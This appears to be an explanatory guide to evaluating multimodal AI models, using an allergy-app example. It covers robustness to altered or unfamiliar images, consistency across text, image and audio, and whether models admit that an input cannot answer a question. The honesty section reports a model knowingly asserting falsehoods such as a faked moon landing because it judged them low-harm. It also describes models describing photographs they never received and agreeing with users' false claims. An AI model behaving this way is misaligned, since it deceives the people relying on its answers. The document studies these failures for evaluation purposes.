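Real studies often fit the line on a transformed scale, because a straight line in plain percentages can predict impossible scores. For example, the line for the label test predicts a shifted accuracy below zero for a model with 5% clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues used the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is accuracy as a fraction. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is the same size as one from 90% to about 93%, because both multiply the odds of a right answer by 1.5. The evaluator converts the prediction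 back to a percentage before subtracting it.

A model can be above the line and still be a poor choice. On one of the video-frame tests, classifiers trained to resist deliberate attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But ResNet-50 networks trained this way scored an average of 8.5 points lower on the difficult frames than the ordinary ResNet-50. They were above the line mainly because their clean accuracy had fallen so far. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also checking whether a method raises shifted accuracy.

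### Altered images in VLM-RobustBench

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of change to the images in two existing benchmarks. Seven of the changes, such as turning the picture upside down, are either on or off, and the other 42 come in three strengths, which makes 133 altered versions. The main comparison covers nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The models answered 869 questions from MMBench, which depends heavily on the images, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, and had to reply with a single letter.

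On MMBench, clean accuracy ranged from 85% to 91%. "Upsampling" at the highest setting, which enlarges the image by a factor of six, was the most harmful change for all nine models and lowered their accuracy by 26 to 34 points. Strong elastic distortion, which warps the picture, lowered it by 23 to 29 points. Turning the image upside down and inverting its colours each lowered accuracy by about 10 points on average. The heaviest JPEG compression lowered the accuracy of the Qwen and InternVL models by less than one point on average.

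Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models understand content well but are fragile when its spatial layout is disturbed. They suggest that warping and resampling disrupt the encoder's image patches, though they did not test this. The drop in accuracy on enlarged images is especially odd, because enlarging a picture should not remove anything from it. An evaluator who sees such a drop should check what the system's resizing software does to large images before attributing it to the model.

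Some of the other drops may overstate the models' failures because the answer key stayed the same for every version, even when the change altered the correct answer. Mirroring an image swaps left and right, and inverting its colours changes the answer to any question about colour. Image style, which many of these changes alter directly, had the largest average drop of any MMBench category. The natural test sets that Taori and colleagues used avoid this problem because people checked the labels on the new images.

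The study also reports that how damaged an image looks does not reliably predict how much accuracy drops. The mildest "glass blur", which resembles looking through textured glass, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on MMBench, more than most changes did at their highest setting. This comparison depends on where the researchers set "low" and "high" for each change, so it does not mean that mild damage is generally worse than severe damage. The pattern within glass blur is more convincing, since the average drop shrank from 7.0 points at the lowest setting to 4.1 at the highest for the Qwen models, and from 9.8 to 7.1 for InternVL. Across all the graded changes, the drop did not grow steadily with strength in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. Many of those drops were tiny, however, and one question accounts for 0.19 points on the MMMU-Pro sample, so a different choice of questions could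 have reversed their order.

Model size did not predict robustness well. Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-30B each lost more than a tenth of their clean accuracy in 3.8% of the MMBench versions, while InternVL3.5-4B did so in 9.8%. Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B both scored 88.4% on the original images, but 62.1% and 54.5% respectively when the images were enlarged sixfold. Any fitted line would predict the same shifted accuracy for both, so their effective robustness differs by 7.6 points whichever reference models an evaluator chooses.

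Drops on MMMU-Pro were much smaller, at 6 to 14 points in the worst condition, but this does not make the models more robust there. Taking the images away altogether cost them only 12 points on average, compared with 47 on MMBench, so there was less to lose. Saxena and colleagues adjust for this with the relative corruption error:

relative corruption error = absolute drop / (clean accuracy − accuracy without the image)

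By this measure, sixfold enlargement removed 66% of the images' benefit on MMBench and 73% on MMMU-Pro. The adjustment also changes the label test results. Without photographs, A scored 60% and B scored 42%. Poor lighting therefore removed 18 of the 24 points that photographs had added to A's score (75%), leaving it at 66%, but only 10 of the 36 points they had added to B's (28%). The measure becomes unstable when images add little to accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, images raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by only 7.1 points, or about 38 questions, and its average relative corruption error was −6.8%, as if damaging the images had helped.

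Here too, the change in overall accuracy understates how many answers changed. At the highest settings on MMMU-Pro, an average of 4.5% of answers went from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 1.7 points.

### Unfamiliar objects in OODBench

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses unaltered images and tests whether models recognise objects they are unlikely to have learned well. These objects are either incidental to the scene, such as a book on a shelf in a picture of a living room, or unusual in form, such as a skateboard shaped like a cake. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about images from two general collections (COCO and LVIS) and two collections of street scenes (nuScenes and Cityscapes). Each object has two questions with opposite answers, such as "Does this image contain a book?" and "Does this image not contain a book?",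 so a model can't improve its score by always answering yes.

The researchers used CLIP and BLIP-2, two older models that score how well a text matches an image, to find the objects. Each model flagged an object if its name matched the image weakly or if the name of something else matched better. The researchers put objects flagged by both models in a hard group and those flagged by only one in an easier group, and checked samples by hand. Objects that neither model flagged served as the familiar comparison.

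All ten models in the study did much worse on the hard group. GPT-4o fell from 92.0% to 65.1%, InternVL2.5-8B from 91.7% to 58.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 90.4% to 68.7%. Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4o's advantage over guessing shrank from 42 points to 15. Accuracy also fell on harder tasks such as counting objects, where GPT-4o was correct in 48% of cases with familiar objects and 36% in the hard group. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

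### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

Lin and colleagues also instructed the models to break the information down step by step. Accuracy on hard objects rose by about 10 points for Gemini and InternVL2 and by nearly 9 for InternVL2.5, while GPT-4o and Llama-3.2 became less accurate on both familiar and hard objects. The results for LLaVA-NeXT show why a drop in accuracy should always be reported with the accuracies used to calculate it. The instruction cut the model's accuracy on familiar objects from 84.8% to 65.0% and left its accuracy on hard objects almost unchanged at 64.4%. The absolute drop between the two groups therefore shrank from 21.6 points to 0.6, which looks like near-perfect robustness even though the model had become worse.

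Some of these losses may come from the scoring. Software searched each response for "yes" or "no", and half of the questions contain a "not". In one published example, GPT-4o was asked whether a street scene did not contain a person, and its response began "Yes, the image contains people". The description was correct, but "yes" is the wrong answer to that question. Longer answers make this kind of confusion more likely.

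VLM-RobustBench also allows a comparison between ordinary Qwen3-VL models and "Thinking" versions trained to reason at length before answering. The figures below are for MMMU-Pro and are calculated from the reported accuracies and drops.

| Model | Clean images | Average of 133 altered versions | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31.5% | 32.0% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 43.5% | 41.0% | 24.4% |
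| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.2% | 34.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 50.0% | 46.2% | 26.9% |

The Thinking models lost more accuracy when images were altered but were still far more accurate on average across the altered images. In the worst condition, their lead of 12 to 15 points almost disappeared. Reasoning may help a model use the information it gets from an image without being able to recover information it missed. On MMBench, where the ordinary models were already close to 90%, the Thinking versions were only about a point more accurate on clean images. The two kinds of model also differ in training and in how they generate text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

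### Deciding what is new to a model

Low accuracy in OODBench's hard group could mean that the objects are unlike the models' training data, or just that they are hard to see. The selection method cannot distinguish these causes, because CLIP and BLIP-2 may give a low score for either reason. It may also favour objects that expose weaknesses the tested models share with CLIP and BLIP-2. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, uses a CLIP model as its image encoder. The researchers tried selecting objects with one to four models and chose two, partly because the tested models did worst on the objects that two had flagged. This choice makes the reported drops in accuracy larger.

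ImageNet-A, an older filtered test, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while stronger ones improved steeply. A model's score on a filtered test therefore depends partly on how it compares with the model used to filter the test.

Lin and colleagues looked for direct evidence by applying the same selection to COCO's training images and checking 50 open models whose training sources are public. For each flagged object, they looked for any mention of it in the text that accompanied that image in training. For 49 of the 50 models, they could be confident that the text mentioned no more than 5% of the objects. But the models had trained on these images, and the check shows only that the text seldom named the object in that picture. The models may have seen thousands of similar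 books or skateboards elsewhere. Many of the 50 models also come from the same families and share training data, so their results are not independent.

The training data of GPT-4o and Gemini are secret, so OODBench infers that the objects were unfamiliar to them from a drop in accuracy about as large as that of two open models. This reasoning is circular if the benchmark is then used to show that unfamiliar objects reduce accuracy. OODBench also compares the hard group for COCO with objects that were difficult for a standard detection program, and only 206 of 5,079 appeared in both sets. That rules out one kind of difficulty but not others, such as small size or clutter. OODBench is better described as a test of incidental and odd-looking objects, which is still useful, since a driver needs to know about a pedestrian at the edge of the scene.

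The same problem affects every test of generalisation for models trained on web-scale data of unknown content, because nobody outside the developer can tell which inputs are new to them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that large web collections already contain blur and compression. Recent models score close to the maximum on older corruption tests, but it is unclear whether they generalise better or have trained on the same distortions. The problem also applies to effective robustness. The 78 standard classifiers had all learned from the same photographs, so the main test was about equally familiar to each. A commercial model trained on many dim photographs, however, would sit above the line for poor lighting because such photographs are not new to it. Taori and colleagues found that larger and more varied training data was the main thing that raised effective robustness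 to natural shifts, which could mean either that the models generalised better or that they had already trained on similar images.

Evaluators have three partial ways round this. The first is to collect new data, for example by photographing packets themselves and keeping the pictures private. This rules out memorised answers, but a new photograph of a common cereal box may closely resemble thousands in the training data. Collecting new data is also slow, and the new questions may be harder than the old ones for reasons unrelated to their novelty.

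Dated data is easier to find. If a product went on sale after the developer finished collecting training data, the model cannot have learned its label. The stated cut-off date may be imprecise, though, and developers sometimes update a model later or connect it to web search. A recent item may also closely resemble older ones. A new flavour of an old biscuit usually comes in nearly the same packet, so a model may need little generalisation to recognise it.

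Synthetic items let the evaluator control what is unusual. LAION-C uses six artificial distortions that its designers expected to be absent even from web-scale data. These distortions proved difficult for GPT-4o and Gemini. The designers also tested people on them, which helps to distinguish a model's weakness from an image that nobody could read. But developers can train on any distortion once it is public, and success on artificial changes may not carry over to natural ones. In the ImageNet study, robustness to synthetic changes was at best weakly related to robustness to natural shifts. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia and MaungMaung, 2026) reports that versions of CLIP trained for robustness can even be more vulnerable to naturally difficult images.

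For the allergy app, the evaluator may not need to know what A and B were trained on. The evaluator could estimate each model's accuracy for the app's users from a random sample of their own photographs, whether or not the labels are new to the model. That distinction matters when someone wants to predict accuracy on next year's packaging or in another country. To support such a prediction, the evaluator could photograph recently launched products and older ones of the same type under the same lighting, and report the difference in accuracy as a change between products, without calling the new ones "out of distribution".

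## Comparing answers across text, images and audio

To test cross-modal consistency, evaluators give a model the same question and the same content in several modalities and compare its answers question by question. For example, an allergy app should give the same answer whether a shopper photographs a label, types out the ingredients or reads them aloud, because the product hasn't changed.

### Keeping the content the same

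Scores from existing benchmarks can't replace a paired test, in which the evaluator changes only the modality. If a model scores 85% on a test about photographs and 65% on one about recordings, it may handle sound worse than images, or the second test may have harder questions.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Consistency in Multimodal Large Language Models*, call a model M consistent if

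M(d, q) = M(K(d), q)

for all content d and questions q, where K converts the content into another modality without losing anything needed to answer q. Whether K meets that condition depends on the question. A typed ingredients list is enough to answer "Does this contain milk?" but not "Which ingredients are in bold?", and many European labels use bold type to mark allergens.

The simplest conversion is a picture of the text. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, object that such pairs mainly test whether a model recognises symbols. Their benchmark covers subjects that have separate notations for text and images, so that a chess position, for example, appears either as a string of characters or as a drawing of the board. The other subjects are chemistry, music and networks. Of the 21 models tested on its 3,200 four-option questions, 18 scored higher on text. GPT-5 answered 80.4% correctly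 from text and 63.2% from images, and gave the same answer to both versions 62.7% of the time. Two unrelated test-takers with those accuracies, whose wrong answers were spread evenly over the options, would already agree on about 53%:

0.804 × 0.632 + (0.196 × 0.368) / 3 ≈ 0.53

However, when each modality has its own notation, one notation may be harder to use than the other. Tang and colleagues traced some of the errors on text to how models split chess and chemistry strings into tokens, so those errors are little evidence of how the models handle ordinary sentences.

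### How REST works

*Same Content, Different Answers* (Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) introduced REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests), which keeps the wording identical and deals with misreading directly. It gives models each question as text, as an image of the text, and as a mixture of the two. In the mixed form of a multiple-choice question, the question is an image and the options are text.

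The questions come from three public text benchmarks (MMLU, ARC and GSM-Symbolic) and SOEBench, a new set of 150 algebra puzzles that no model could have seen in training. To make the images easy to read, the researchers left out long questions and mathematical typesetting and used large black letters on white. They also asked each model to transcribe every image. Each model's main results cover only the questions where it transcribed every letter and digit correctly.

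REST has three measures:

RER (render-equivalence rate) = questions with the same answer in all forms / all questions

MMC (max modal coverage) = questions right in at least one form / all questions

CFR (cross-modality failure rate) = questions right in some forms but not all / questions right in at least one form

Suppose a model answers ten questions in three forms. It gets six right in all three and two right only as text. It gets the other two wrong in every form, giving the same wrong answer each time to one and different wrong answers to the other. Its RER is (6 + 1)/10 = 0.7, its MMC is 8/10 = 0.8, and its CFR is 2/8 = 0.25.

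The extra 1 in the RER is a repeated error. Now suppose a worse model takes the two questions that the first model got right as text and gives each the same wrong answer in every form. Its RER is higher, at 0.9, and its CFR is lower, at 0, so it looks better on both measures. Only its MMC is worse, dropping to 0.6.

Real models can also be consistent but wrong. On GSM-Symbolic, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny gave the same answer in all three forms to 20.3% of the questions, but it was right in all three on only about 0.2%. In the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4V's results on a set of mathematical reasoning questions matched across text and images 92% of the time, but it was right on only 40% of the text versions and 36% of the images. It must therefore have been wrong in both forms on at least 56% of the questions. An evaluator can guard against this problem by also reporting the share of questions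 that the model gets right in every form, which equals MMC × (1 − CFR), or 0.6 for the first model above.

Guessing affects the other two measures. A model that guesses independently on each of three forms of a four-option question is right at least once 58% of the time and has a CFR of about 97%. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's CFR of 97.8% on MMLU is therefore probably due more to its inability to answer the questions than to any difference between text and images.

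### What REST found

RER ranged from 6.6% to 90.7% across the 15 models. Most of the models were small, and all date from 2025 or earlier. The table below shows some of the results, and its first two columns are averages over the four sets of questions.

| Model | RER | CFR | Questions transcribed perfectly | MMLU as text | MMLU as image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 8.7% | 99.0% | 89.3% | 87.8% |
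| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 8.9% | 98.2% | 90.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7% | 13.6% | 97.5% | 83.3% | 83.5% |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4% | 19.6% | 95.3% | 82.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 26.0% | 98.8% | 84.4% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3% | 40.3% | 98.3% | 81.6% | 78.4% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9% | 82.3% | 94.0% | 47.0% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6% | 98.0% | 70.3% | 29.5% | 25.3% |

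Misreading explains little of this inconsistency, because including the questions that models had transcribed wrongly lowered RER by less than two points for every model. A model can also have similar accuracy across forms but give different answers to many of the same questions. InternVL3-14B was almost equally accurate on the text and image versions of MMLU, yet its answers to about 18% of the questions differed between at least two of the three forms.

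Most models did better on text. Van Sprang and colleagues considered whether this was because the models had seen the public benchmarks as text in training, and concluded from SOEBench that the preference for text is inherent. The SOEBench results don't strongly support that conclusion. Nine of the 15 models were more accurate on the text version and six on the image version, and several of the differences were only one or two puzzles. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B were 18 and 12 points better on text, but InternVL3-2B was 19 points better on images. Familiarity with the public questions may therefore explain part of the overall preference for text.

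Telling models to transcribe the image before solving the problem did not reliably help. On SOEBench, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy by 10 points but cut InternVL3-2B's from 33% to 9%.

The inconsistency also occurs with images other than pictures of text. The researchers asked six models yes-or-no questions about chess positions, shown as a photograph of a real board, a drawing or text. RER ranged from 58.5% to 77.5%. GPT-5-mini was right 96.4% of the time from text and 94.0% from the drawing, but only 61.5% from the photograph.

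### Resolution and colour in REST+

REST+ uses 1,085 MMLU questions and compares the text version of each with ten image versions. Nine of the images combine three fonts with three resolutions, and the tenth has coloured text. REST+ resembles the corruption tests described earlier, but it measures agreement as well as accuracy.

The highest RER fell from 90.7% on REST to 72.1% on REST+, and InternVL3-14B overtook GPT-5-mini. The scores are not comparable, because REST+ requires eleven answers to match and REST requires only three. If a model gives its usual answer 97% of the time, independently in each version, three answers will match about 91% of the time and eleven only about 72%. A large drop could therefore occur even if the models handled the new images as well as the old ones.

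Comparisons within REST+ are more useful. Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 94.3% of the images perfectly at the highest resolution and 57.4% at the lowest, and its RER on all questions fell from 76.3% to 53.6%. When the researchers counted only perfectly transcribed images, its RER no longer fell, so misreading seems to explain the drop. GPT-5-mini's RER still fell from 84.0% to 75.1% with that control, so low resolution can change an answer even when the model can read every word. The control is imperfect because the questions a model can transcribe at low resolution may differ from those it can transcribe only at high resolution.

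Font made little difference, but most models were more accurate with red or yellow text than with black. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 86.8% on red text and 81.9% on black text at the same resolution. However, each question appeared in only one colour, so the red score comes from about a sixth of the questions. Many models did well on the red and yellow questions and badly on the blue ones, which could mean that the blue questions were harder. The evaluator would have to show every question in every colour to find out.

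### Using repeated runs as a baseline

A model may answer differently for a typed label and a photograph because its answers vary from run to run. Van Sprang and colleagues reduced this variation by setting the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero where they could. GPT-5-mini does not allow this setting, and they report no repeated runs.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that between 6% and 21% of answers to multiple-choice questions on two benchmarks, BBQ and Safety-Bench, were inconsistent across repeated runs of the same prompt. The rate depended on the benchmark, on whether the researchers used the chat interface or the API, and on whether web search was on. GPT-5-mini's answers differed across modalities on 9.3% of REST questions, and ordinary variation between runs could account for some of those differences.

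To separate the two effects, an evaluator can run each version twice and compare agreement within a modality with agreement between modalities. These figures for models A and B are invented:

| Answers compared | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Typed label, two runs | 97% | 88% |
| Photograph, two runs | 95% | 86% |
| Typed label and photograph | 86% | 84% |
| Average within a modality, minus agreement between modalities | 10 points | 3 points |

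Model A gives the same answer across text, images and audio slightly more often than model B, but the modality affects A's answers more. B's main problem is that its answers vary even when the input stays the same.

The last row has an exact interpretation. For one question, let pₖ be the probability that the model gives answer k to the typed label and rₖ the probability that it gives that answer to the photograph. If the runs are independent, the expected difference is

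½ Σₖ (pₖ − rₖ)²

This is zero only if the model gives each answer with the same probability in both modalities. For a test such as REST, which requires three answers to match, the baseline should also use three runs.

### Adding audio and video

*XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to sound. It has 10,220 items, each in text, audio and visual form (images or video). A question has a context in one modality and four options in another. For example, a model might get a recording of a dog barking and choose from four pictures, or get a picture of a dog and choose from four recordings. Every item appears in all six combinations of context and option modality, which makes 61,320 questions.

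| Context → options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual → text | 88.6% | 76.3% | 95.6% |
| Text → visual | 79.8% | 59.6% | 91.8% |
| Audio → text | 71.0% | 62.0% | 92.4% |
| Text → audio | 64.4% | 55.4% | 91.1% |
| Visual → audio | 60.8% | 50.5% | 86.4% |
| Audio → visual | 58.9% | 48.0% | 91.5% |

The content is less strictly equivalent than in REST, because a singer's portrait and a recording of their song share only the singer's identity. But people scored above 86% in every combination, which suggests that each form usually contains enough information.

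To measure the effect of replacing one modality with another, Wang and colleagues add up two differences in accuracy. For replacing text with audio, the sum is

(visual → audio − visual → text) + (audio → visual − text → visual)

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this is (60.8 − 88.6) + (58.9 − 79.8), or about −49 points. Since the figure adds two differences, the average loss is about 24 points. Scores fall by about 16 points on average when audio replaces visual content, and by about 8 when visual content replaces text.

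The study also measures stability by the standard deviation of the six accuracies, which has the same weakness as RER. PandaGPT's standard deviation is only 0.5 points because it scores about 25%, the same as guessing, in every combination. XModBench also compares total accuracies, which can hide disagreements like InternVL3-14B's.

Swapping the modalities of the context and the options also changed accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.8 points higher when given an image or video and asked to choose a text label than when given the label and asked to choose the image or video. Qwen2.5-Omni's gap was almost 17 points. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to training data in which text is usually the output. Part of the gap may come from the task, because choosing among four images means interpreting four images instead of one. People also scored 3.8 points higher when choosing text labels.

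Users often supply sound and pictures together. The researchers tested three Gemini models with the answer options given as text, comparing each model's accuracy when it received both audio and visual content against its accuracy with the better of the two alone. Receiving both raised accuracy by 2.6 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lowered it by 5.4 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. An extra modality can therefore make answers worse even when it carries relevant information. MMDG-Bench, covered later, also tests combinations of three modalities.

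XModBench's audio-visual questions can often be answered from one source. For *C3PO*, Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that should require several. The benchmark has about 3,400 items combining text, audio, images and video. Some items spread the evidence across sources. For example, a silent video shows all the steps of a task, a recording describes only the later ones, and the model has to name the steps the recording leaves out. In other items, the sources contradict each other. People answered 88.6% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.2% and Qwen3-Omni, the best open model, 44.0%.

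On items that required combining evidence, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74% with video and audio and 51% when there was also an image, though only 47 of these items had all three. On contradictory items, it scored 65% without an image and 86% with one, probably because the image could resolve the contradiction between the video and the audio. These comparisons use different items, so they don't isolate the effect of adding a modality as a paired test would. The models used to build the test may also have affected the scores. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the items, which could favour Gemini models, and Qwen3-Omni judged all the answers that did not match the key exactly, including its own.

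### When the inputs contradict each other

Disagreement between paired versions shows that the modality affects a model's answers. To find out which modality the model follows when it receives both, evaluators need a separate test with conflicting sources.

Earlier studies of image-and-text models mostly found that the models favoured text over images. In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that accept text, images and audio, and found that most favoured images. Each of the 1,000 test items combines a sentence, an image and a sound, each about a different subject, such as an animal, a vehicle and a musical instrument. The model chooses which of the three subjects the item is mainly about. Eight of the ten models chose the subject of the image more than half the time, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 82% of cases. The other two chose the subject of the text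 52% of the time. No model chose the subject of the audio more than 21% of the time.

Yet *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), which also mixes conflicting text, audio and video, reports that models strongly favour text. The difference may come from the texts used, which are narrative passages written by people in this benchmark and short statements such as "the bird is squawking" in the study by Yan and colleagues. A preference measured with one kind of text may not hold for another, so evaluators should use texts as long and detailed as the ones users supply.

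A further control, replacing the recording with its transcript, can show whether a model handles contradictions poorly in general or only between modalities. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026), Gemini followed text that contradicted a recording in 16.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 23.2%. With the transcript in place of the recording, so that two texts conflicted, the rates fell to 1.6% and 0.9%. Gemini's higher rate with audio is unlikely to be due to misrecognised speech, because it was more accurate from the audio alone than from the transcript.

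Mukherjee and colleagues likewise attribute 86% to 95% of the failures of ten models on C3PO to following one modality and ignoring the others. Average accuracy also differed by 56 points between the hardest and easiest types of contradiction. In the hardest, a recording gave a confident but wrong explanation of an event whose real cause was visible in the video. In the easiest, a spoken or written disclaimer indicated which evidence to disregard, and a separate image helped to resolve the contradiction.

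In *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026), which tests conflicts between sound and images, training raised the share of answers that followed the audio from 42.8% to 61.3%. But the share of outputs with no readable answer also rose, from 0.6% to 8.2%.

Which source a model should follow depends on the question. If a user asks what someone says in a recording, the model should follow the recording, whatever an accompanying picture shows. If a user of an allergy app types that a chocolate bar is vegan but the photographed label lists milk powder, the app should report the milk and point out the contradiction. If two labels for the same product disagree and nothing shows which is current, the app should report both or ask for more information.

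Benchmarks differ in how they expect a model to respond to contradictions. C3PO assumes that each contradiction has one correct resolution, whereas *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* treats abstention as a desirable response. *Tri-PvP* (2026) scores three behaviours separately: acknowledging the conflict, reporting what every source contains, and declining to answer or asking for clarification. A single accuracy score would hide these differences, so the evaluator needs to write down the expected behaviour for each item before testing. The test also needs items without contradictions, because otherwise a model that always warns of a conflict would look perfect.

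### What happens inside the models

Van Sprang and colleagues looked for a link between inconsistency and how models represent text and images. They gave open models 1,000 photographs, each paired with a matching word, supplied both as text and as an image of the written word. For each modality, they averaged the embeddings and measured how often an image's closest match among the words was the correct one. Models that matched images and words more reliably also tended to have a higher RER. This correlation covers at most 11 models, and might arise because generally better models do well on both measures. The researchers leave open whether bringing the representations closer would make answers more consistent.

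In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, Cho and Park (2026) went further by changing the representations directly. They gave three models items from XModBench in audio and image versions with identical options. For each version, they recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before it chose A, B, C or D.

They trained a simple classifier to predict the model's choice from this state. The classifier used only three directions in the space of possible states, which they call the Answer Subspace. Three are enough for four options because only the differences between the options' scores matter. They then removed those directions and trained a second classifier on what remained, to predict whether the two versions would receive different answers. It was right 64% to 72% of the time, on a measure where guessing gives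 50%, and did better than a classifier that used only the Answer Subspace. Two directions carried most of the useful information.

Those two directions predicted disagreement but did not seem to control it. When Cho and Park shifted the model's state along them, the answers changed no more than after shifts in random directions. At the highest strength, shifting the state within the Answer Subspace changed 83% to 100% of answers. Cho and Park also took items on which the two versions agreed and shifted the state for only one version. This created disagreement in 77% to 100% of cases, compared with 5% to 25% when they shifted both.

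Moving the part of the state that encodes the answer unsurprisingly changes the answer. The experiment shows one way to create disagreement, but not why the audio and image states diverge. More usefully, it shows that a signal can predict disagreement without offering a way to prevent it, which is a reason for caution about correlations such as the one in REST. The signal may partly reflect how hard or ambiguous an item is. It also requires the internal states from both versions, so an evaluator who has only the photograph can't use it to predict whether the typed label would get a different answer.

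## Measuring honesty when the input does not support an answer

A model that gives different answers to a photographed label and its typed text is wrong at least once, but not necessarily dishonest. Questions that the input can't answer are a test of honesty. For example, a shopper may ask about ingredients but photograph only the front of the packet, which doesn't list them, or the upload may fail. An honest model would say that it can't answer from the input. Evaluators measure how often a model does this by asking such questions. They also ask questions that the input can answer, because otherwise a model that declined every question would get a perfect score.

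### Four kinds of unsupported answer

Suppose a chocolate bar's label lists milk. The allergy app can mislead its user in at least four ways.

| Failure | Example | A check that helps to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving wrongly | The model reads "milk" as "malt" on a creased label | Repeat the question with a clear photograph |
| Inventing detail | The model gives a best-before date that the photograph cuts off | Ask about details outside the frame |
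| Claiming to have seen an input that never arrived | The model describes the label after a failed upload | Remove the photograph |
| Yielding to a false description | The user writes that the bar is dairy-free, and the model agrees | Ask with and without the user's claim |

A misreading is mainly a failure of accuracy, because the photograph contained the answer. *MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes hallucination, which concerns whether a model's output is correct, from honesty, which concerns whether the model recognises that it can't answer reliably. Failures of accuracy and honesty can overlap in practice, since a model that confidently misreads a smudged word also overstates what the photograph shows.

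The third failure differs from the first two because the model is wrong about its own situation. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 calls such errors "situational hallucinations" and tests them separately from errors about the world. These errors are also easier to fix, because an app can check whether an upload arrived but can't easily check whether the ingredients are in the frame.

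### What behaviour shows about intent

A behavioural test can show that a model described a photograph it never received, but not that it meant to deceive anyone. The model may have detected that the photograph was missing and concealed this. It may instead have used an internal stand-in for the image, as Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest, or continued the conversation in the way its training made likely. The shopper is equally misled in each case, so the rate is worth knowing, but it measures unsupported claims, not lies. Refusals are just as ambiguous, since a model may decline because it detected that the ingredients were out of frame or because it declines most questions about allergies.

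Evaluators can better judge whether a false answer is intentional by separately measuring what the model believes. The text-only benchmark MASK elicits a model's belief, then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure from a user or a system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest on this test than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5.1 recognised that claims such as a faked moon landing were false, but it asserted them anyway, partly because it judged the response to be "low-harm". This is much better evidence of a knowing falsehood than a wrong answer alone, although written reasoning may not fully reflect how a model reached its answer.

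### How MoHoBench works

MoHoBench contains only questions that its designers consider unanswerable from the image. The questions fall into four types, illustrated here with the designers' example photograph of elephants by water.

| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context dependent | 3,122 | Why the elephants have gathered there |
| False premises | 2,623 | A question that assumes a snowy tundra and a blizzard |
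| Subjective or philosophical | 3,983 | Whether the scene evokes a sense that all living things are connected |
| Vague description | 2,430 | A question about "the thing" |

Four models, including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, wrote a question of each type for each of about 50,000 images, nearly 800,000 questions in all. Most of the images were ordinary photographs from COCO. The others came from HaloQuest, an earlier test of visual hallucination that includes AI-generated pictures. Zhu and colleagues then gave the questions to five models and kept those that at least three attempted to answer. o1 checked that the remaining questions fitted their types, which left more than 80,000. From these, the researchers chose 12,158 questions covering 2,334 images.

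This filter makes the benchmark hard by design. At most two of the five models declined each question that was kept, so their average rate of declining on that first pass cannot have exceeded 40%. The researchers later tested 28 models, including these five. As with OODBench, the results are useful for finding weaknesses, but they probably overstate how often models would answer unanswerable questions from ordinary users.

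The main measure is the refusal rate:

refusal rate = responses judged to be refusals / all questions

The judge, o3-mini, receives the text but not the image. It counts corrections such as "The image does not depict..." and hedges such as "It's difficult to say for certain..." as refusals if the response gives no definite answer. The definition needs to be this broad for false premises, where the best response is usually to correct the user.

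GPT-4o then scores the reason given for each refusal from 1 to 10. A refusal without a reason gets at most 3, a vague or contradictory reason gets 4 to 6, and a clear one that fits the image gets 7 or more. GPT-4o also scores the helpfulness of every response, including refusals. The instructions for that score favour answers that address the question directly and don't require GPT-4o to check whether the image supports them, so a fluent but made-up answer can score highly.

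The automated judgements matched those of human annotators 91.4% of the time in a sample covering 105 images. As a baseline, if refusals were as rare in the sample as in the full results, a judge that never reported a refusal would have agreed with the annotators roughly 79% of the time on whether models refused.

### What MoHoBench found

The 28 models refused 21.3% of the questions on average. Llama-3.2-90B refused the most (55.3%) and QVQ-72B the fewest (7.4%), though both are large. Phi-3.5, with only 4.2 billion parameters, refused 30.0%. Among the models not made by OpenAI, size accounted for about a fifth of the variation in refusal rates. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

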